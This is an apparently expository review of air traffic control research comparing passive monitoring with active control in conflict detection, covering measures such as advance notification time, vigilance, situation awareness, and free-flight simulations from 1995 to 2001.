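# Passive monitoring versus active control in air traffic conflict detection experiments

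## What controllers do and how conflict detection is measured

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart, mostly by watching a radar display and telling pilots by radio where to fly. In the mid-1990s, American aviation planners proposed free flight, under which pilots would choose their own routes and keep clear of one another while controllers monitored them. Researchers began using simulators to test how this would affect controllers. They mainly ask whether someone who only watches traffic notices a developing conflict as soon as someone who directs the traffic. They also ask whether the answer applies to people who watch a machine do the work. That question is still open in practice, and CANSO's *Monitoring* (2022), an article from the trade association of air navigation services, notes that planned changes seem to push the controller towards a monitoring role.

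### The sector and its tools

The early experiments simulate en route control, the handling of aircraft flying between airports at altitude. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a review of the human side of air traffic control, describes that work as it was when the research began. About twenty regional centers covered the United States. Each divided its airspace into sectors, irregular blocks with a floor and a ceiling, so one controller's traffic could fly directly above another's. A busy sector had two controllers. One watched the radar and kept aircraft apart, while the other handled flight data and coordination. In quiet periods one person did both jobs.

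*Effect of Free Flight Conditions on Controller Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness* (Endsley, Mogford and colleagues, 1997) used a real sector run from Jacksonville, Florida. The sector starts at 24,000 feet and has four main streams of traffic. Pilots leaving Orlando call its controller while still climbing, and the controller clears them to their final altitude when there is room.

The radar display shows each aircraft as a symbol with a short trail of marks behind it, from which the controller can judge its heading and recent speed. Text next to the symbol, called the data block, gives the aircraft's call sign, altitude and ground speed. In the 1990s controllers also had a rack of flight strips, slips of paper that carried each flight's plan. They wrote their instructions on the strips, and might set one at an angle to remind themselves that the flight would need attention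 later.

A clearance is an instruction or permission that a controller gives a pilot, such as to climb to a certain altitude or turn to a certain heading. The pilot reads it back, and the controller listens for mistakes. A handoff takes place when an aircraft nears the edge of the sector. The controller offers the aircraft to the next sector's controller with a few keystrokes, that controller accepts it with another keystroke, and the pilot changes radio frequency.

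In the 1990s, the separation minimum required en route controllers to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, with 2,000 feet at higher altitudes. *Domestic Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum (DRVSM)* reports that American controllers began using the 1,000-foot minimum between 29,000 and 41,000 feet also on January 20, 2005. The horizontal minimum is still 5 miles in most en route airspace, although *Section 5. Radar Separation*, part of the Federal Aviation Administration's rules for controllers, allows 3 miles in some designated areas up to 23,000 feet.

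A loss of separation happens only when the horizontal and vertical distances between two aircraft are both below their minimums at the same time. Two airliners can therefore cross safely with their symbols touching on the display if one is far enough above the other. A conflict is a pair of aircraft that will lose separation unless someone acts, though some papers use the word for the loss itself.

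Controllers therefore have to predict conflicts from a display that shows where aircraft are now. They mentally extend the aircraft's paths and compare arrival times at the points where those paths meet. The National Research Council points out that an orderly flow can quickly be disrupted when a pilot asks to climb out of turbulence or the wind slows one type of aircraft more than another. Either change can create a conflict between two flights that would otherwise have missed each other.

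### Three roles, one pair of aircraft

Suppose Flight 12 is coming from the northwest and Flight 80 from the southwest, both at 33,000 feet and 480 knots, which is 8 nautical miles a minute. Their routes cross at right angles, and each aircraft is 51.5 miles from the crossing point. In six minutes, each will be 3.5 miles from that point, and they will lose separation as the distance between them falls to 5 miles. About 26 seconds later, both would reach the crossing point.

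Under active control, the controller has both the authority and the responsibility to direct aircraft. Flight 80 and Flight 12 are at the same altitude on converging routes, so the controller radios Flight 80 to turn 20 degrees left and pass behind Flight 12. The controller must also check that the turn does not send Flight 80 towards a third aircraft, and remember to put it back on course. Pilots have to comply. *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control* (Willems and Truitt, 1999) describes the system of the time, in which a pilot could depart from an assigned heading, altitude or route only with the controller's approval or in an emergency.

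Under passive monitoring, the pilots have that authority. The crew of Flight 80 sees Flight 12 on a cockpit traffic display and decides for itself to turn. The controller sees the same radar picture as before but issues no clearances, and at most reports the conflict by pressing a button or saying so. Willems and Truitt created this role by having simulated aircraft cross the sector without the controller's help, with automatic handoffs and data block updates. They told controllers only to monitor the traffic, because they wanted to see what controllers would do with so little guidance.

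Free-flight plans left controllers some authority. Endsley and colleagues describe the controller's expected role as monitoring traffic and acting once a separation problem appears, and controllers in their simulations could overrule a pilot's change of course when safety required it. This power gives a monitor a reason to think about solutions, which someone who can only press a button to report a conflict lacks, so it is worth checking which role an experiment used.

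The third role is supervising automation. Software projects both flight paths, predicts the loss of separation, chooses a turn for Flight 80 and, in the most automated designs, sends the instruction to the aircraft. The controller watches and steps in when the software fails. A conflict probe only predicts conflicts and alerts the controller, who still decides what to do. If the system also issues the instruction, the controller can override it and is often responsible if it goes wrong.

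The second and third roles look alike to the controller, since in both somebody or something else is keeping the aircraft apart. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) suggested that losing authority and information "may have similar implications" for the controller whether pilots or automation take over. The conjecture is reasonable, but two differences could matter. A mistake by one crew need not spread to other flights, whereas a fault in shared software could affect every pair of aircraft in the sector. A controller who supervises software also works with the same system every day and comes to rely on it or distrust it, which is unlikely to happen in the same way with a stream of unfamiliar pilots.

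### Misses, false reports and advance notification time

Counting losses of separation is a poor way to compare these roles. Losses are rare even in simulators, and Endsley and colleagues recorded only 13 in 80 runs, too few for firm statistical conclusions. Also, a monitor who cannot issue clearances cannot prevent a loss, so the count does not measure how well that person was watching. Willems and Truitt therefore treated their computer-recorded performance measures as meaningful only under active control.

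Experimenters can measure detection instead. They script the traffic so that certain pairs will lose separation at known moments, and then record whether and when the controller reports each pair. A missed conflict is one that the controller never reports before separation is lost. A false report names a pair that would have passed safely. Advance notification time measures how early a correct report comes:

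advance notification time = scripted moment of lost separation − moment of report

Flights 12 and 80 will lose separation 360 seconds into the example. A controller who reports the conflict at 120 seconds gives 240 seconds of notice, and one who reports it at 240 seconds gives 120. Both have detected the conflict, but the later report leaves fewer ways to resolve it. If Flight 80 turns 20 degrees left with four minutes remaining, it passes 8.7 miles from Flight 12. The same turn with two minutes remaining brings them within 4.8 miles of each other, just under the minimum, even before allowing for the radio call and the time the aircraft takes to turn. The controller would then need to use a sharper turn or a change of altitude.

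The two measures can give completely different results over a whole session. The table shows hypothetical results for one controller who encounters four scripted conflicts in each role.

| Scripted conflict | Notice under active control | Notice under passive monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| First | 280 seconds | 190 seconds |
| Second | 240 seconds | 150 seconds |
| Third | 230 seconds | 140 seconds |
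| Fourth | missed | missed |
| Average of those reported | 250 seconds | 160 seconds |

The controller misses one conflict in four whether monitoring passively or controlling actively. A study that counted only misses would show no difference between the roles, even though monitoring reduces the warning time by a minute and a half.

Average notification times can be misleading because a missed conflict has no notification time and so is left out of the average. If the monitor in the table had also missed the third conflict, the average notice would have risen from 160 seconds to 170 even though performance was worse. Notification times are safe to compare only alongside the number of misses, and preferably on the same conflicts.

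False reports also matter, because someone who reports every doubtful pair will look quick and miss very little. But a false report is not always a mistake. If two aircraft seem likely to pass 6 miles apart and the wind is uncertain, many controllers would rather act than wait, and the script will count that caution as an error.

Under active control, the scripted loss of separation never happens once the controller turns Flight 80, so the experimenter has to use the time at which it would have happened. The controller might also move Flight 80 for an unrelated reason and remove the conflict without noticing it. Or the controller might spot the conflict early but wait, because one of the pilots could be about to request a different altitude. If detection time is measured at the clearance, that wait looks like slow detection. The comparison between roles is fairer when detection is measured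 by a separate button press, which can be used in both.

### Workload and the controller's picture

Detection times do not explain why one role might be slower than another. For that, researchers usually turn to two further quantities.

Mental workload is how much of a person's capacity a task takes up, and the simplest way to measure it is to ask the person. In the Air Traffic Workload Input Technique, a tone sounds every few minutes and the controller presses a number from 1 to 10. Willems and Truitt used a five-minute interval. If a controller didn't answer within 20 seconds, their software entered a 10, in effect treating silence as overload. The NASA Task Load Index is a questionnaire given at the end of a session, with separate questions about mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and the person's own performance.

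Ratings depend on how well people judge themselves, so experimenters often add a secondary task that the controller does when the traffic allows. Slow or poor performance on it suggests that the traffic leaves little spare capacity. Experimenters can also measure heart rate variability, the natural variation in the time between heartbeats, which tends to fall with mental effort. This needs no response from the controller, but speaking changes breathing, which in turn affects the heartbeat. That makes it harder to compare a role that involves talking to pilots for half an hour with one that involves sitting in silence.

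The National Research Council treats underload as a concern along with overload, so someone who reports a low workload while monitoring traffic may or may not be watching it well.

The other quantity is situation awareness, which controllers call "the picture". It consists of knowing where the aircraft are, what their movements mean and where they will be soon. The two main ways to test it are based on different ideas of what having the picture involves.

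The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests what the controller can recall. Endsley and colleagues stopped each simulation at four random moments and blanked the radar screen. The controller received a map showing only the sector's boundaries and navigation points, and marked where every aircraft had been. The controller then answered questions about those aircraft, such as their altitude and heading, which sector an aircraft would enter next, and whether it was complying with its clearance. The score depends on how accurate the answers are.

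With the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the simulation keeps running and the display stays in view. An experimenter calls the phone at the controller's workstation, asks a question, and measures how long the controller takes to answer. Willems and Truitt asked six questions in each 30-minute session, half about the present (which of two aircraft is higher?) and half about the future (which will reach a certain intersection first?).

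The argument for SPAM is that controllers don't need to memorize what is on the screen. Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, argue that good awareness can consist in knowing where to look, and they note that controllers are sometimes surprisingly bad at recalling information they would normally have in front of them. If so, a poor SAGAT score may show only that the controller was relying on the display. SPAM's weakness is that the call adds to the controller's work, so a controller in the middle of a clearance may answer slowly for reasons unrelated to awareness. Durso and colleagues reduced that problem by starting the timer only after the controller had picked up the phone and heard the question. Researchers are still studying whether the questions themselves change what people attend to, and *Reactivity Effects of Situational Awareness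 SPAM Questionnaires on Enroute ATC* (2026) examines this with inexperienced participants.

Whether a question is about the present or the future may matter as much as the method. Durso and colleagues tested twelve air traffic control instructors and counted the control actions each had left to carry out when a session ended. Instructors who were better at questions about the future had fewer actions left. Those who were better at questions about the present had more, perhaps because they focused on the current picture at the expense of what came next. The sample was small, but a conflict always lies in the future, so a monitor could answer every question about present altitudes correctly without noticing that Flights 12 and 80 are going to conflict.

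## Evidence on watching versus doing before 1995

Psychologists had worried about controllers watching instead of acting for years before aviation planners proposed free flight. In the 1980s, they were concerned about the effect of computers. The Federal Aviation Administration was planning Automated En Route Air Traffic Control (AERA), a series of aids that would alert controllers to conflicts and suggest solutions, and most observers expected the controller to become more of a monitor as the aids improved. Much of the evidence about how this would affect controllers came from other tasks, and it was mixed.

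### Long watches

The oldest evidence concerns how long people can keep looking for rare signals. During the Second World War, British airmen searching for submarines by radar seemed to miss more echoes as a watch wore on, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of their job. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes his test, in which a pointer moves around a blank dial one small step each second. Twelve times every half-hour, the pointer jumps twice the usual distance, and the watcher has to press a key. The test lasts two hours.

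Mackworth's participants missed about one in six double jumps of the clock pointer during the first half-hour and about one in four after that, although the jumps were easy to see for anyone paying attention. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement. Most of the decline came early in the session, and people who alternated half-hours of watching and rest largely avoided it.

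A controller who only monitors traffic also waits for rare events, but a radar display gives the controller far more to think about than a blank dial. *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989) reports an experiment closer to the real job. Forty university students with no air traffic training monitored a simulated radar console for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two diagonal routes that never crossed. Three times in each half-hour, three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude to signal a broken transponder. Six times in each half-hour, two aircraft on the same route had the same altitude, and in half of those cases they were on course for a conflict. The students had 90 seconds to spot each pair. They then judged whether it was a real conflict and, if so, gave one aircraft a new altitude that the computer proposed.

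Half the students worked unaided. The others had an aid that displayed a message for each same-altitude pair, except for two real conflicts that the researchers programmed it to miss. One came about 15 minutes into the session and the other near the end. The researchers told the aided students that the aid would miss a few pairs and that catching them was an important part of the job. They still expected these students to rely on the aid too much and do worse than the unaided group on the same conflicts, especially towards the end.

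| Conflicts that the aid missed | Aided students | Unaided students |
|---|---|---|
| Early conflict: detected | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Early conflict: average time | 28.2 seconds | 14.1 seconds |
| Late conflict: detected | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Late conflict: average time | 26.0 seconds | 23.9 seconds |

Thackray and Touchstone concluded that the aid had not made the students less alert or less efficient. The detection counts support this conclusion, but the aided students took twice as long as the unaided students to find the first conflict that the aid missed. This difference was statistically significant, and a few of the aided students took a very long time. The gap had almost closed by the end, mainly because the unaided students had slowed down. The aided students might also have trusted the aid less after seeing it fail once.

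Conflict detection worsened over the long watch with or without the aid. All nine failures to detect these conflicts came in the last half-hour. Across all the same-altitude pairs, the unaided students took an average of 19.8 seconds to detect a conflict in the first hour and 30.4 in the second. Yet they found the Xs as quickly at the end as at the start, and nobody missed one. Thackray and Touchstone (1988) had found the same pattern with an earlier version of the task in *An Evaluation of the Effects of High Visual Taskload*. Fatigue seems to delay detection of signals that people have to work out, but not of those that stand out on the screen. Controllers have to work out most developing conflicts, so the vigilance decrement is a reasonable concern for them.

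The 1989 experiment provides less evidence about giving up control, because both groups resolved the conflicts they found. It compared monitoring with an aid to monitoring without one. The aid also failed twice in two hours, and Thackray and Touchstone acknowledged that real systems would probably fail far less often, which might make people more complacent.

A person's other tasks may affect monitoring as much as the length of the watch does. The National Research Council cites experiments that Raja Parasuraman and colleagues published in 1993, in which people caught failures of an automated system very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, but did worse when they also had manual tasks. They monitored automation better when its reliability varied, presumably because they trusted it less. These results suggest that a controller who only monitors might do rather well, at least for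 a while.

### Remembering what one has done

Another argument against passive monitoring concerns memory, and it applies even to short watches. Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, gave people pairs of words to learn. Sometimes they read both words, such as "rapid" and "fast". Sometimes they saw only the first word, the initial letter of the second, and a rule such as "synonym", and had to produce the second word themselves. They remembered the words they produced better than the words they read.

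*Automation and Cognition in Air Traffic Control* (Vortac, Edwards and colleagues, 1994) cites this finding to support the claim that people remember their own actions better than actions they watch. The claim is plausible, but the finding comes from people producing synonyms, which is a very different task from directing aircraft.

V. David Hopkin, of Britain's Royal Air Force Institute of Aviation Medicine, made the argument about controllers specifically. In a 1988 report on the AERA plans, he warned that automation could hurt performance by taking away the controller's hands-on work with flight strips. *How Controllers Compensate for the Lack of Flight Progress Strips* (Albright, Truitt and colleagues, 1996) quotes an example he gave in 1989. A controller who sets a strip at an angle remembers why, because moving it was the controller's own idea. If a computer manages the strips, the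 controller might see the same information but remember less of it.

The argument also applies to clearances. Before clearing Flight 80 to 33,000 feet, a controller has to think about which other aircraft are near that altitude, and may remember Flight 12. If Flight 80's crew chooses the altitude instead, it appears in the data block without the controller having thought about it.

How much this matters depends on how much a controller needs to remember. Altitudes and speeds stay on the screen, so forgetting them may do little harm if good awareness is partly knowing where to look, as Durso and colleagues argue. Hopkin's argument is stronger for things the display doesn't show, such as which pairs of aircraft the controller has already checked and why one of them needs another look.

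Studies of controllers gave him some support. The National Research Council describes an early experiment by Whitfield and colleagues (1980) in which controllers could accept a computer's solutions to conflicts. They tended to accept them when busy and short of time, and they lost some of their mental picture of the traffic. Lamoureux and colleagues expressed a similar view in the aviation safety magazine *HindSight* in 2024. They report that controllers stay in control through continuous interaction, including using the mouse to inspect objects on the display, and they consider this physical activity critical to forming a coherent picture.

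### Taking away the flight strips

In the early 1990s, the Federal Aviation Administration was preparing to replace paper strips with an electronic list, so Hopkin's claim had practical consequences. Vortac and colleagues tested an extreme version of the change. ("O. U. Vortac" was a joint pen name for Durso and two fellow psychologists at the University of Oklahoma.) They recruited 20 instructors from the agency's academy, all experienced en route controllers, and had each direct simulated traffic in two half-hour scenarios. Ten used strips as usual. The other ten had strips that showed only 4 of the usual 31 items of information. They could not write on these strips, and the researchers had glued the holders together so that the strips could not be moved.

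When the researchers stopped the second scenario and asked both groups to mark the aircraft on a blank map, the restricted group placed 44 percent with the right call sign and the normal group 30 percent. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if Hopkin were right that handling strips helps people remember traffic.

The restricted group also did better at remembering to do things later. Before entering the sector, three pilots made requests, such as for a lower altitude, that the controller did not yet have authority to grant. The controller had to tell the pilot to wait, then remember the request once the aircraft arrived. Controllers in the restricted group granted more of these requests and tended to grant them sooner. They also seemed to plan better. The researchers asked everyone to draw the paths the aircraft would follow over the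 next ten minutes, then compared the drawings with what five selected flights did. The restricted group predicted 16 of the 20 turns their aircraft made, and the normal group predicted 14 of 27.

Vortac and colleagues suggest that record-keeping takes up attention, and that controllers without it can take a more strategic view of the traffic. They add that these controllers should be able to see conflicts further ahead, but the experiment did not test this.

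Some of their other results fit this explanation less well. Controllers with attention to spare should answer a ringing phone faster, but the restricted group took 27.7 seconds on average and the normal group 23.1, though the difference was not statistically significant. The restricted group also had about one more route change left to make at the end of the first scenario. The planning result is also ambiguous. Controllers in the normal group later turned 13 of the 20 aircraft for which they had planned no turn, compared with 4 of 17 in the restricted group. The normal group may have planned worse, or they may have noticed sooner that a turn had become necessary.

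Albright and colleagues removed the strips completely. Twenty controllers from the Atlanta en route center worked familiar airspace for 25 minutes with strips and 25 minutes with only a notepad. Without strips, they called up flight plans on the computer about 22 times instead of 6, and took 35 seconds instead of 24 to grant a pilot's request. But they spent 19 minutes looking at the radar instead of 14. Neither their workload ratings nor an expert's ratings of their performance changed much. Several controllers said they'd had less time to watch the radar without strips, although they had watched it for nearly five minutes longer.

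These experiments are good evidence against the idea that controllers need all their routine activity to keep the picture. However, Vortac and colleagues had only ten people in each group and warned that they could have missed a small drop in performance, which would still matter in a job where errors can kill people. More importantly, the controllers in both studies still looked for conflicts, decided what to do and gave pilots their clearances, while the researchers took away information and clerical work. A narrower version of Hopkin's argument could therefore still be true, in which deciding what aircraft should do maintains the picture and writing it down adds little.

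### Out of the loop

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, removed decision-making from the participants' task. The out-of-the-loop problem is that people take over a task more slowly or less well when they have not been performing it themselves. Possible causes are that their skills fade, that they stop paying close attention because the automation usually works, that they get less feedback, and that they take in information passively without using it to make decisions.

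The experiment used a car navigation task in which an expert system, software that applies rules to recommend a decision, could help choose a route. It compared five levels of control:

- The person decided without help.
- The system recommended a choice and the person decided.
- The system chose, but acted only if the person agreed.
- The system chose and acted unless the person vetoed it.
- The system decided and acted alone.

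When the expert system failed in Endsley and Kiris's experiment, people who had relied on it took longer to make decisions than people who had been working manually, and the slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. These problems were worse under full automation than at intermediate levels, which kept people partly involved. People who had been watching the system still knew the basic facts on the screen but had a poorer understanding of what those facts meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing.

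This is more consistent with the flight-strip studies than it may seem. Controllers who lost their clerical work still made the decisions, and their understanding did not decline, whereas participants who left the decisions to the expert system understood less.

Results from a car-routing task are still hard to extend to a sector full of aircraft. Endsley and Kiris measured how quickly people took over after a failure, whereas a passive monitor may only have to report a conflict and never take over. Controllers have also spent years learning to read the display they monitor, so experience might make up for some of the lost involvement.

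### Predictions for a controller who only monitors

None of these researchers was predicting the result of a free-flight simulation, so the table below extends their reasoning to passive monitoring.

| Theory | Expected effect of monitoring | When it should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | More late and missed conflicts | Small at first, growing over a long watch |
| Memory for one's own actions | Poorer recall of aircraft and their changes, perhaps later detection | Within minutes, once an active controller has clearances to remember |
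| Freed attention | Equal or earlier detection | Almost at once, especially in heavy traffic |
| Out-of-the-loop problem | Poorer understanding, later detection and slower takeover | After a fairly short time without making decisions, most visibly when the monitor has to step in |

When monitors fall behind active controllers helps to separate declining vigilance from other explanations. If monitors report conflicts later in the first ten minutes of a session and the gap stays the same for the next twenty, vigilance is a poor explanation, because the gap should have grown. Vigilance is much more likely if both roles start out equal and the monitors fall behind in the second half-hour. The 30-minute runs that Willems and Truitt later used were too short to show this second pattern, which limits what they can reveal about long watches. An experiment that separates these explanations needs similar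 conflicts early and late in a long session, with active controllers working for as long as the monitors.

The amount of traffic should matter too. Active controllers in a busy sector spend much of their time talking to pilots, so a monitor who doesn't have to talk could have far more time to search for conflicts. If freed attention is the main effect, monitoring should help most when traffic is heavy. If Hopkin's argument is right, it should help least then. A controller who has assigned the altitudes and headings already knows something about how the aircraft fit together, while a monitor has to work this out from the screen, and that work grows quickly with the number of aircraft, from 45 possible pairs for ten aircraft to 190 for twenty.

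The two effects could also cancel each other out, so finding no difference at one level of traffic wouldn't show that the controller's role is unimportant. Comparing advance notification times in moderate and heavy traffic is a better test, and Metzger and Parasuraman made that comparison directly in 2001.

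## The first free-flight simulations, 1995 to 2001

### What free flight asked of controllers

After the government deregulated American airlines in 1978, they began lobbying for more fuel-efficient routes and fewer delays. *Advancing Free Flight Through Human Factors* (1995), the report of a Federal Aviation Administration workshop, describes how the pressure peaked in 1993, when several carriers and their trade association called for a new approach and named it free flight. The agency then worked with the industry to define the idea through RTCA, a nonprofit that advises the agency. Under RTCA's 1995 definition, aircraft operators would have "the freedom to select their path and speed in real time". Controllers could restrict a flight only to keep aircraft apart, avoid overloading an airport, protect reserved airspace or ensure safety, and only as far as the problem required.

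In 1998 the National Research Council set out three complaints from the airlines. Fixed airways rarely follow the shortest path between two cities. Controllers sometimes delay or refuse route changes that would have been safe. And radar locates aircraft less precisely than satellite navigation does, so controllers have to leave more space between them. Lopez, writing in the magazine *Flight International*, cited a NASA estimate that free flight could save more than $1 billion a year. The Council cited a simulation in which free flight saved 6 percent of fuel on cross-country routes, but warned that flights might arrive in a bunch and have to queue near the airport, losing much of the time they had gained.

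RTCA's plan put two zones around each aircraft. The inner one, the protected zone, was never to touch another aircraft's protected zone. The outer one, the alert zone, extended much further. Pilots could maneuver as they liked until two alert zones met, and then a pilot or controller would decide whether an aircraft had to change course. Lopez described controllers as intervening only to prevent accidents.

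The term "free flight" covered both free routing and free maneuvering. With free routing, an airline picks a direct route in advance, but the pilot still needs a clearance to change it. Free maneuvering also lets the pilot turn, climb and avoid other aircraft without a clearance. Free routing makes the traffic less orderly but leaves the controller in charge of it, while free maneuvering turns the controller into a monitor. An experiment that introduces both at once can't show which one caused a problem.

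The National Research Council's panel thought free flight could weaken the controller's picture of the traffic in several ways. It repeated Hopkin's argument about memory for one's own actions, which is the only one of its arguments that concerns watching instead of acting. The panel also expected trouble from the loss of fixed routes and evenly spaced altitudes, because controllers build their knowledge of a sector around its permanent features. Finally, free-flight rules would probably define danger by the time left before two aircraft meet, and controllers can see distance on a radar display much more easily than time.

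The panel concluded that giving pilots broad authority carried risks, and that nobody could confidently predict a gain in safety without much more research. It preferred to keep authority on the ground because controllers would still be responsible for overall safety even in the advanced versions of free flight, and it thought their authority should match that responsibility. It also worried that when authority passed between cockpit and ground, each side might think the other was in charge. It proposed instead a larger choice of direct routes that would stay fixed from day to day, with controllers approving any exceptions. This would have kept the structure of the traffic and the controller's role in directing it.

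In practice, controllers kept their authority. *National Airspace System* (1998), a General Accounting Office report to Congress, describes a gradual program in which new tools would let controllers offer pilots more flexibility while still making the final decisions. The simulations of the late 1990s therefore tested a job that no controller had done.

### The Jacksonville experiment

Endsley and colleagues ran one of the first systematic tests. Ten controllers from the Jacksonville center each spent three days working simulated traffic under four sets of rules. For each set, they practiced for an hour and then worked two recorded runs, for a total of 80. Traffic volume was similar throughout, and the controllers had the ordinary radar display and flight strips of the time.

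| Condition | Routes | What happens when a pilot wants to deviate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal control | Usual airways | The pilot asks and waits for a clearance |
| Direct routes | Mostly straight lines between airports | The pilot asks and waits for a clearance |
| Announced deviations | As above | The pilot tells the controller and starts the change at the same time |
| Unannounced deviations | As above | The pilot starts the change without telling the controller |

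Each run included two moving storms and an area of turbulence, so pilots had good reasons to change course. The people playing the pilots followed scripts with 13 to 18 deviations per run. In the unannounced condition, for example, an aircraft might start climbing to 39,000 feet to save fuel. The controller had to notice the climb and radio the pilot to ask about it, and could then let the climb continue, choose another altitude or send the aircraft back down.

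Later writers tend to repeat the number of losses of separation, which Endsley and colleagues call operational errors. There were 13, and 7 of them happened when pilots deviated unannounced, more than in the other three conditions combined. The researchers tested this pattern with Cochran's Q, which uses only whether each controller had a loss of separation in each condition, and got Q = 6.75 and p = .080. If the conditions made no difference, a pattern at least this uneven would turn up about 8% of the time, above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. Endsley and colleagues advised caution, but when the National Research Council cited the experiment a year later, it wrote that more losses occurred where pilots had the most authority and did not mention that the difference was not significant.

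The evidence on awareness is stronger. In the SAGAT freezes, controllers placed fewer aircraft on the map in the two conditions with free deviations than under normal control. They were worse at naming the sector an aircraft would enter next in all three free-flight conditions. With direct routes and with unannounced deviations, they were also worse at identifying which flights the weather was affecting or would soon affect. Their knowledge of altitudes, speeds and headings did not change significantly.

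These findings should be discounted somewhat. The executive summary lists seven kinds of awareness as having fallen significantly, but three of them, all concerning whether aircraft were carrying out their clearances, missed the significance threshold (p = .057 to .079). The analysis also appears to count each of about 320 freezes as a separate observation. Thirty-two freezes from one controller provide less evidence than one freeze from each of 32 controllers, so the differences may be less reliable than they look. Controllers were also asked which pairs of aircraft had lost separation or would lose it on their current courses, which is very close to conflict detection itself, and Endsley and colleagues report no significant effect of free flight on the answers.

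Controllers reported higher mental workload on the NASA Task Load Index in all three free-flight conditions than under normal control, although monitoring is supposed to be the easier job. The ratings they gave every five minutes during the runs were only about 7 percent lower under normal control, a difference that could have been due to chance. The researchers checked whether the end-of-run questionnaires reflected only the busiest or the final minutes, and found that they did not.

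The observers, supervisors from the Jacksonville center, rated the controllers' overall performance lower when pilots could deviate freely. They also thought controllers set priorities less well when the deviations were unannounced. The controllers rated their own performance about the same in every condition (p = .955), and the two sets of ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of .08.

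The data are too thin to show that the controllers were getting worse without realizing it, which would be worrying in a monitor. Missing answers seem to have left only about five controllers in the comparison of self-ratings. The observers could see which rules were in force, and may have marked controllers down for dropping habits that made less sense under free flight, such as keeping the strips up to date. They saw no significant difference in how well controllers kept aircraft apart. Neither the controllers' nor the observers' ratings were related to the number of losses of separation.

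### How passive were the controllers?

Endsley and colleagues concluded that awareness might suffer if controllers had to act as passive monitors, and they thought something like the out-of-the-loop problem had probably occurred. But the controllers in their experiment were still active. They could overrule pilots, and their radio calls were about as frequent and as long as under normal control. They also typed about as many commands and gave about as many altitude and heading changes. Only speed changes became less common, which the researchers explained by noting that controllers mostly use speed to space out aircraft following one another along an airway.

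The conditions also changed in steps, which helps show where the problems began. Moving from normal control to direct routes changed only the routes, yet workload on the NASA questionnaire was already higher, and controllers were worse at predicting where aircraft would go next. They also placed fewer of the aircraft under their own control, a difference that was significant only in this condition. A loss of authority can't explain these differences, because controllers still approved every deviation in advance.

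The next step, from direct routes to announced deviations, changed the controller's authority most. Controllers no longer approved maneuvers beforehand and could only cancel them. Endsley and colleagues report no significant difference between these two conditions on any measure, so the experiment offers no direct evidence that this loss of authority did harm. However, with ten controllers, they could easily have missed a modest effect, and a controller who hears about every maneuver and can cancel it is still quite involved.

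The final condition removed the announcements. The controller could intervene as before, but had to discover each maneuver on the radar. The 7 losses of separation occurred in this condition. If that increase was real, the most likely explanation is that controllers didn't know what pilots were about to do.

Endsley and colleagues held a similar view. They considered whether higher workload had reduced controllers' awareness, or whether controllers had worked harder because they felt their awareness slipping. They decided it was simpler to attribute both the higher workload and the reduced awareness to less predictable traffic. Some of the controllers seem to have reached that conclusion too. They began asking pilots about their plans as the aircraft entered the sector, which recovered some of the information they had lost under free flight. The controllers had spent only a few hours under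 each set of rules, and with more practice they might have found other ways to adapt.

The experiment is therefore better evidence about unpredictable traffic than about passive monitoring. It also suggests a problem with free flight as RTCA proposed it, which would have made traffic less predictable whether controllers were monitoring passively or controlling actively.

### Watching pilots keep themselves apart

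Galster and colleagues (2001), in *Air traffic controller performance and workload under mature free flight*, gave controllers a role much closer to passive monitoring. Raja Parasuraman, whose work on automation the National Research Council had cited, was a co-author. En route controllers monitored a circular sector with a 50-mile radius while the aircraft kept themselves apart. Of the four 30-minute scenarios, two had 11 aircraft and two had 17. At each traffic level, one scenario included conflicts and self-separating aircraft and the other did not.

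Galster and colleagues use "conflict" to mean an actual loss of separation. When one occurred, a red circle appeared around each of the two aircraft. A monitor's report was useful as a warning only if it came before the circles appeared.

The controllers also had to recognize self-separation events, in which one aircraft changed altitude or speed to avoid another. This would matter a great deal under free flight, because pilots would settle most conflicts themselves and the controller would have to pick out the few they had not. Hoekstra (2002) reports in *Free Flight with Airborne Separation Assurance* that, in simulations of direct routing with traffic as heavy as Western Europe's, each aircraft could expect about one predicted loss of separation an hour. Since every conflict involves two aircraft, a sector with 12 aircraft would have about six an hour. A controller who fails to see that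 a pilot has already turned away might order a second maneuver that isn't needed or that undoes the first.

With 17 aircraft, controllers had trouble detecting conflicts and recognizing self-separation in good time. Their workload also rose, as measured by their own ratings and a secondary task. Some of this is expected, because increasing the number of aircraft from 11 to 17 raises the number of pairs to check from 55 to 136.

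That increase affects active controllers too. The main limitation of the experiment is that the controllers were monitors in all four scenarios, so they could not be compared with controllers directing the same traffic. An active controller with 17 aircraft would also have had to talk to pilots, and might have found the conflicts even later. Galster and colleagues showed that monitoring heavy traffic is hard, but their experiment gives no reason to think that it is harder than controlling it.

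Controllers who were relieved of issuing clearances did not cope comfortably with 17 aircraft for half an hour. This counts against the idea that removing that task frees up plenty of attention. Fatigue from a long watch is an unlikely explanation because the sessions were so short.

### The Dutch experiments

Researchers at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory were studying the same proposal from both the ground and the cockpit. Hoekstra's group worked on the cockpit and went further than RTCA. In the group's mature form of free flight, ground staff no longer keep aircraft apart and only limit how many enter the airspace. This removes the problem of passive monitoring, but it also removes the controller as a backup.

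Other researchers at the laboratory studied what would happen if the controller stayed. In *Free Flight and the Air Traffic Controller*, Hilburn, Bakker and Pekela (1998) made an exploratory analysis of the human factors. Hilburn and Pekela (1999) brought together four experiments in a paper with the same main title. The first two used computer-generated aircraft and simulated pilot responses to examine controllers' workload and their ability to monitor free-flight traffic.

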